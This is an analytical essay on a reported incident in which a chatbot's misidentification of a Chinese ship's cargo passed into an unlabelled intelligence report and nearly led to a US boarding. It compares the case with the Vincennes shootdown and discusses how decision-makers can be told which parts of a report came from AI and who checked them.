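The episode began with intelligence from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii about the ship's manifest, the list of goods on board. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, which retells CNN's account, reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command put this material into a chatbot. The chatbot combined it with public sources and classified intercepts, and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, then circulated it. The military began preparing to intercept the ship. Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the report more closely, discovered how the analyst had produced it and called the operation off.

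By then military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* notes that two of CNN's four sources described the boarding party and two described the aircraft. One source said the report "almost started a war". Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* points out that there isn't enough public evidence to know whether boarding the ship would have led to fighting.

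Many outlets repeated the story, but they all relied on CNN's anonymous sources, so their reports add little evidence to CNN's article. The Pentagon and the Pacific command did not respond to CNN's questions. Three senators later asked for an investigation, but Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material the senators released doesn't independently establish what happened.

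CNN couldn't determine which chatbot the analyst used, whether it was a commercial or government product, or what the ship was really carrying. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* adds that nobody has said what checks the report went through, or whether the analyst knew about the mistake before the report circulated. The published accounts also don't mention any reasons the chatbot gave. It may have explained at length why the listed goods suited a weapons programme, or given only a one-line answer. If it did give reasons, the analyst may have left them out of the report.

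The mistake was about the ship's cargo, and any judgement about intentions would have been based on it. If a ship is carrying parts for a nuclear weapon, someone probably means to supply a weapons programme, but that could be a government, a company or a smuggler. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not say where the ship was going, and the accounts don't describe what American officials concluded about China's aims.

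China's leaders would have had to judge American intentions too. They could have found out that the cargo was harmless, and might then have seen the boarding as a deliberate provocation with an invented excuse. Chivvis and Kavanagh worry that people will mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate act. That worry applies even more strongly here, because American troops would have carried out the boarding.

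A false claim about cargo is easier to catch than a false claim about motives. Officials found the false claim about the cargo by going back to the original intelligence. If the chatbot had correctly identified the goods as machine tools and then argued that China was sending them to prolong the war, officials could have used the manifest to confirm what the goods were, but not to check the argument about why China was sending them.

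### How a chatbot's answer became a trusted report

After the analyst missed the chatbot's error, the people who received the report were less likely to catch it because they didn't know that a chatbot had made the identification. CHIP's *Fałszywy raport AI poruszył wojsko. To już nie jest zabawna halucynacja chatbota* (2026) calls this a kind of authority laundering. Someone who reads a chatbot's answer knows to be careful with it, but the next person sees a standard report from an analyst, sent through the normal channels. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes the report as formatted like any other and adds that commanders treated it as accurate.

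Hiding the source and using the official format are separate problems. An informal email saying that the ship was carrying nuclear parts would also have hidden the chatbot's role, but a commander might have asked how the writer knew. A standard report could have included the fact that AI had identified the cargo.

Commanders are usually right to trust a standard report. Suppose analysts have properly checked 900 of every 1,000 such reports, and 95 percent of those are correct. The other 100 each contain an AI finding that nobody has checked, and 60 percent of those reports are correct. In total, 91.5 percent of the reports are correct, so a commander who needs to be 80 percent sure before acting would act on all of them. But the 100 unchecked reports contain 40 of the 85 errors. If those reports were labelled, the commander could send back only those 100 for checking, which might remove nearly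 half of the errors.

Wartime pressure may also have contributed. Several veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI increases the pressure on analysts to produce reports quickly, and that younger analysts who are used to these tools may trust them too readily. The officials were describing their impressions, not measured effects, and war puts analysts under pressure even without AI. The war may also have made the report easier to believe. The war had begun over the American vow not to let Iran have nuclear weapons, as Hindustan Times notes, so officials already had reason to expect shipments like the one the report described.

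A false report can gain official authority without AI. The Cipher Brief's *Sustaining Decision Advantage* notes that American intelligence agencies adopted common analytic standards after the attacks of September 2001 and their flawed assessment of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's early work on AI, also blames human failings for recent targeting errors. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, he believes that a command has no excuse for not verifying its intelligence, and that the military let targeting decline as a career over two decades. If he is right, a shortage of experienced people to check the AI may matter as much as the AI's mistakes.

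### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and fired about seven minutes after the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Members of the crew had mistakenly reported an F-14 fighter descending towards them, although the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing and sending a civilian identification code.

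The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had worked properly and suggested that stressed crew members had unconsciously distorted what they saw to fit the attack they expected.

Aegis recorded the aircraft's height and code, and some of the crew misread or misreported them. Kahn and colleagues simplify this by treating it as a case of people rejecting a system's correct identification, which would mean reading "this is an airliner" and deciding that the computer is wrong. The investigation recommended looking at ways to show on the ship's large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. A short explanation, such as "civilian code, climbing", might also have helped the crew, because they could have checked it against the data in seconds. But they expected an attack so strongly that they might not have believed it.

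These cases don't suggest a simple rule about how far to trust a machine. The American military nearly acted on a chatbot's mistake in 2026, but the Vincennes crew erred by overlooking correct data. Petrov was right to distrust his system when he dismissed the Soviet satellite warning in 1983. Both American mistakes fitted what people already feared in the middle of a conflict.

### Why one case can't show how common the problem is

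The ship episode shows that a chatbot's mistake can pass through an official report and set off a military operation, but not how often this happens. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million defence personnel used the Pentagon's GenAI.mil service within five months and entered tens of millions of prompts. Many of those prompts may have been unrelated to intelligence, and the figures don't show how many contributed to a report or how many answers were wrong. One of CNN's sources said the error was not an isolated case, but gave no number.

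News reports could make such failures look either more or less common than they are. Journalists are much more likely to hear about an operation that troops abandoned at the last moment than about an analyst who spotted a chatbot's mistake at once, or a chatbot that corrected an analyst's. But many errors may go unnoticed. If a false report had merely led the military to watch a harmless ship for a week, perhaps nobody would have discovered the mistake.

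The published accounts also don't show whether an explanation persuaded anyone. The analyst may have found the chatbot's reasoning convincing, or accepted a bare answer because there was no time to check it. The commanders may have read an argument about the cargo, or just a sentence in a familiar format. No similar group of officers received the same finding in a different form, so these possibilities can't be separated.

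An official investigation could settle some of this. Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked that inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, have unrestricted access to the incident. They also asked about a strike in Minab, Iran, in which an AI targeting platform reportedly relied on outdated geographical data, and about any other serious failures the government had not disclosed.

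If the military kept the analyst's prompt and the chatbot's answer, investigators could see whether the chatbot gave reasons and which of them reached the final report. They could also enter the same prompt fifty times and count how often the chatbot mentioned nuclear components. One mention would mean the analyst had received a rare error, while forty would mean that something in the manifest or the model consistently caused the error. Investigators could then show officers versions of the report with and without the AI label and the reasons, to measure how much each affected the officers' judgement. Unlike in the real case, the officers would know that no ship was waiting.

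### Chatbots that imitate foreign leaders

Some intelligence tools deal with intentions directly. In January 2025 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had spent two years developing a chatbot that lets its analysts question virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers, which answer in character. The CIA has long used public information and material from spies to write profiles of leaders to help predict what they will do.

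An analyst could use this to notice possibilities that a written profile missed. For example, the analyst might ask the virtual president of the neighbouring state how he would respond if the prime minister called up her reserves, and why. The reply might mention a fear of looking weak to his generals, and the analyst could then look for signs of that fear in the cables. Holmes and Wheeler hope AI can give this kind of help.

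The tool's answer is still an AI explanation, and the first person makes it sound as if the leader himself were giving his reasons. If the tool has learned mainly from his speeches, it may repeat what he wants other governments to believe. Secret reports could correct for this, but only if the CIA's sources knew what he really thought. In the war games, Lamparth and colleagues' models and Payne's tended to play much the same way whatever character they were given, which is another reason to doubt the tool. The CIA's tool may be better, since the agency has far more detailed material and newer models.

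The CIA has not published any test of the tool's predictions, and the newspaper's account doesn't show that any prediction influenced a decision. The agency could test the tool by recording its predictions for each leader and comparing them with what the leader does. Over several years, with dozens of leaders, this would produce a useful record of ordinary decisions, but it would include few surprise attacks.

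More recent reports describe much wider use of AI in the CIA's analysis but don't mention virtual leaders. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that the agency has produced an intelligence report with no human involvement. The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, expects "AI co-workers" in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It*, Ellis expects these systems to draft reports, find patterns in large amounts of data and test analysts' conclusions. An AI that tests conclusions could protect against mistakes like the one about the ship if it doesn't make the same errors as the first system.

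### Telling decision-makers that AI was involved

Before the ship episode, British officials were already considering how to present such material. Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, commissioned *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024) from the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI and data science. The institute interviewed people across the UK's intelligence agencies, assessment bodies and other departments. It concluded that AI was valuable to analysts, and that failing to adopt it could undermine the authority of their assessments. But it also warned that AI could worsen existing problems with bias and uncertainty, and make it harder for analysts to explain the limits of what they were reporting.

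The institute recommended presenting the information in layers. An assessment should make sense to a reader with no technical knowledge, and details of the AI system's performance and limitations should be available on request. It also recommended training for analysts and decision-makers, a formal accreditation programme for AI systems, and short, optional expert briefings before high-stakes decisions that depend on AI-enriched intelligence.

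The interviews show what officials thought would work, but didn't test it. Experiments with the public suggest that people may not read optional information. In Kim and colleagues' study, for example, participants mostly left the sources unread. A briefing just before the decision seems more promising, since an expert could tell the cabinet which claims nobody has checked. But the cabinet could decline an optional briefing if it were in a hurry, as it is most likely to be in an emergency.

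In October 2024, alongside National Security Memorandum 25, the Biden administration issued a framework that prohibited agencies from circulating intelligence analysis based solely on AI output unless it carried a warning that readers would recognise. It isn't clear that this rule would have covered the ship report, because a human analyst had supplied the intelligence and sent out the result. The three senators criticised the Trump administration for revoking the memorandum.

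Schuler (2026) notes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the Pentagon still has principles requiring its AI systems to be traceable, reliable and governable. But CNN found that different organisations use different tools and safety procedures, and have no single standard for verifying AI output. The Cipher Brief reports that CIA analysts are still experimenting with how to check and cite AI-assisted findings. They also have to work out how much confidence to place in these findings and how to tell the AI's synthesis from an analyst's own judgement.

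The senators want tradecraft standards to ensure that no intelligence report contains an AI-generated error. No agency could guarantee that, just as none could guarantee reports free of human error. Waiting for perfect tools would also have drawbacks. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, has said that a risk-free approach doesn't exist (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*). A more achievable rule would require someone other than the author to check the original sources before any operation that could start a war. Officials did this with the Chinese ship, but only after the aircraft had taken off.

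An "AI-assisted" label would probably do little on its own. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people became more cautious when they saw the chatbot's instructions, but not when they saw only a label. As AI spreads through the agencies, the label could also appear on nearly every report and no longer help anyone decide which ones to check. A more useful label would include the analyst's question and show which claims came from the AI and who had checked them.

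Daniel Suitor, a former government targeting analyst who now works for a company that sells AI to intelligence agencies, proposes a similar record. In ExecutiveBiz's *Legion's Daniel Suitor Talks AI in the Intelligence Cycle*, he says each report should keep the customer's original question, the origin and known limits of its sources, the evidence for and against the judgement, earlier judgements, remaining doubts, and what the AI proposed and the analyst accepted or rejected. In his example, an analyst pastes only the body of a report into an AI system and knows what was left out, but the person who reviews the result does not. The problem he describes is real, though his company would benefit if agencies bought systems that keep such records.

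With a record like this, a commander could have traced the claim about nuclear components back to the manifest. For a claim about intentions, such as the claim that the neighbouring president's circle sees past restraint as weakness, the record might point to a cable in which a diplomat reported hearing it, or show that the model added it without support from the cables. The prime minister could then tell whether anyone had reported the claim, though not whether it was true.
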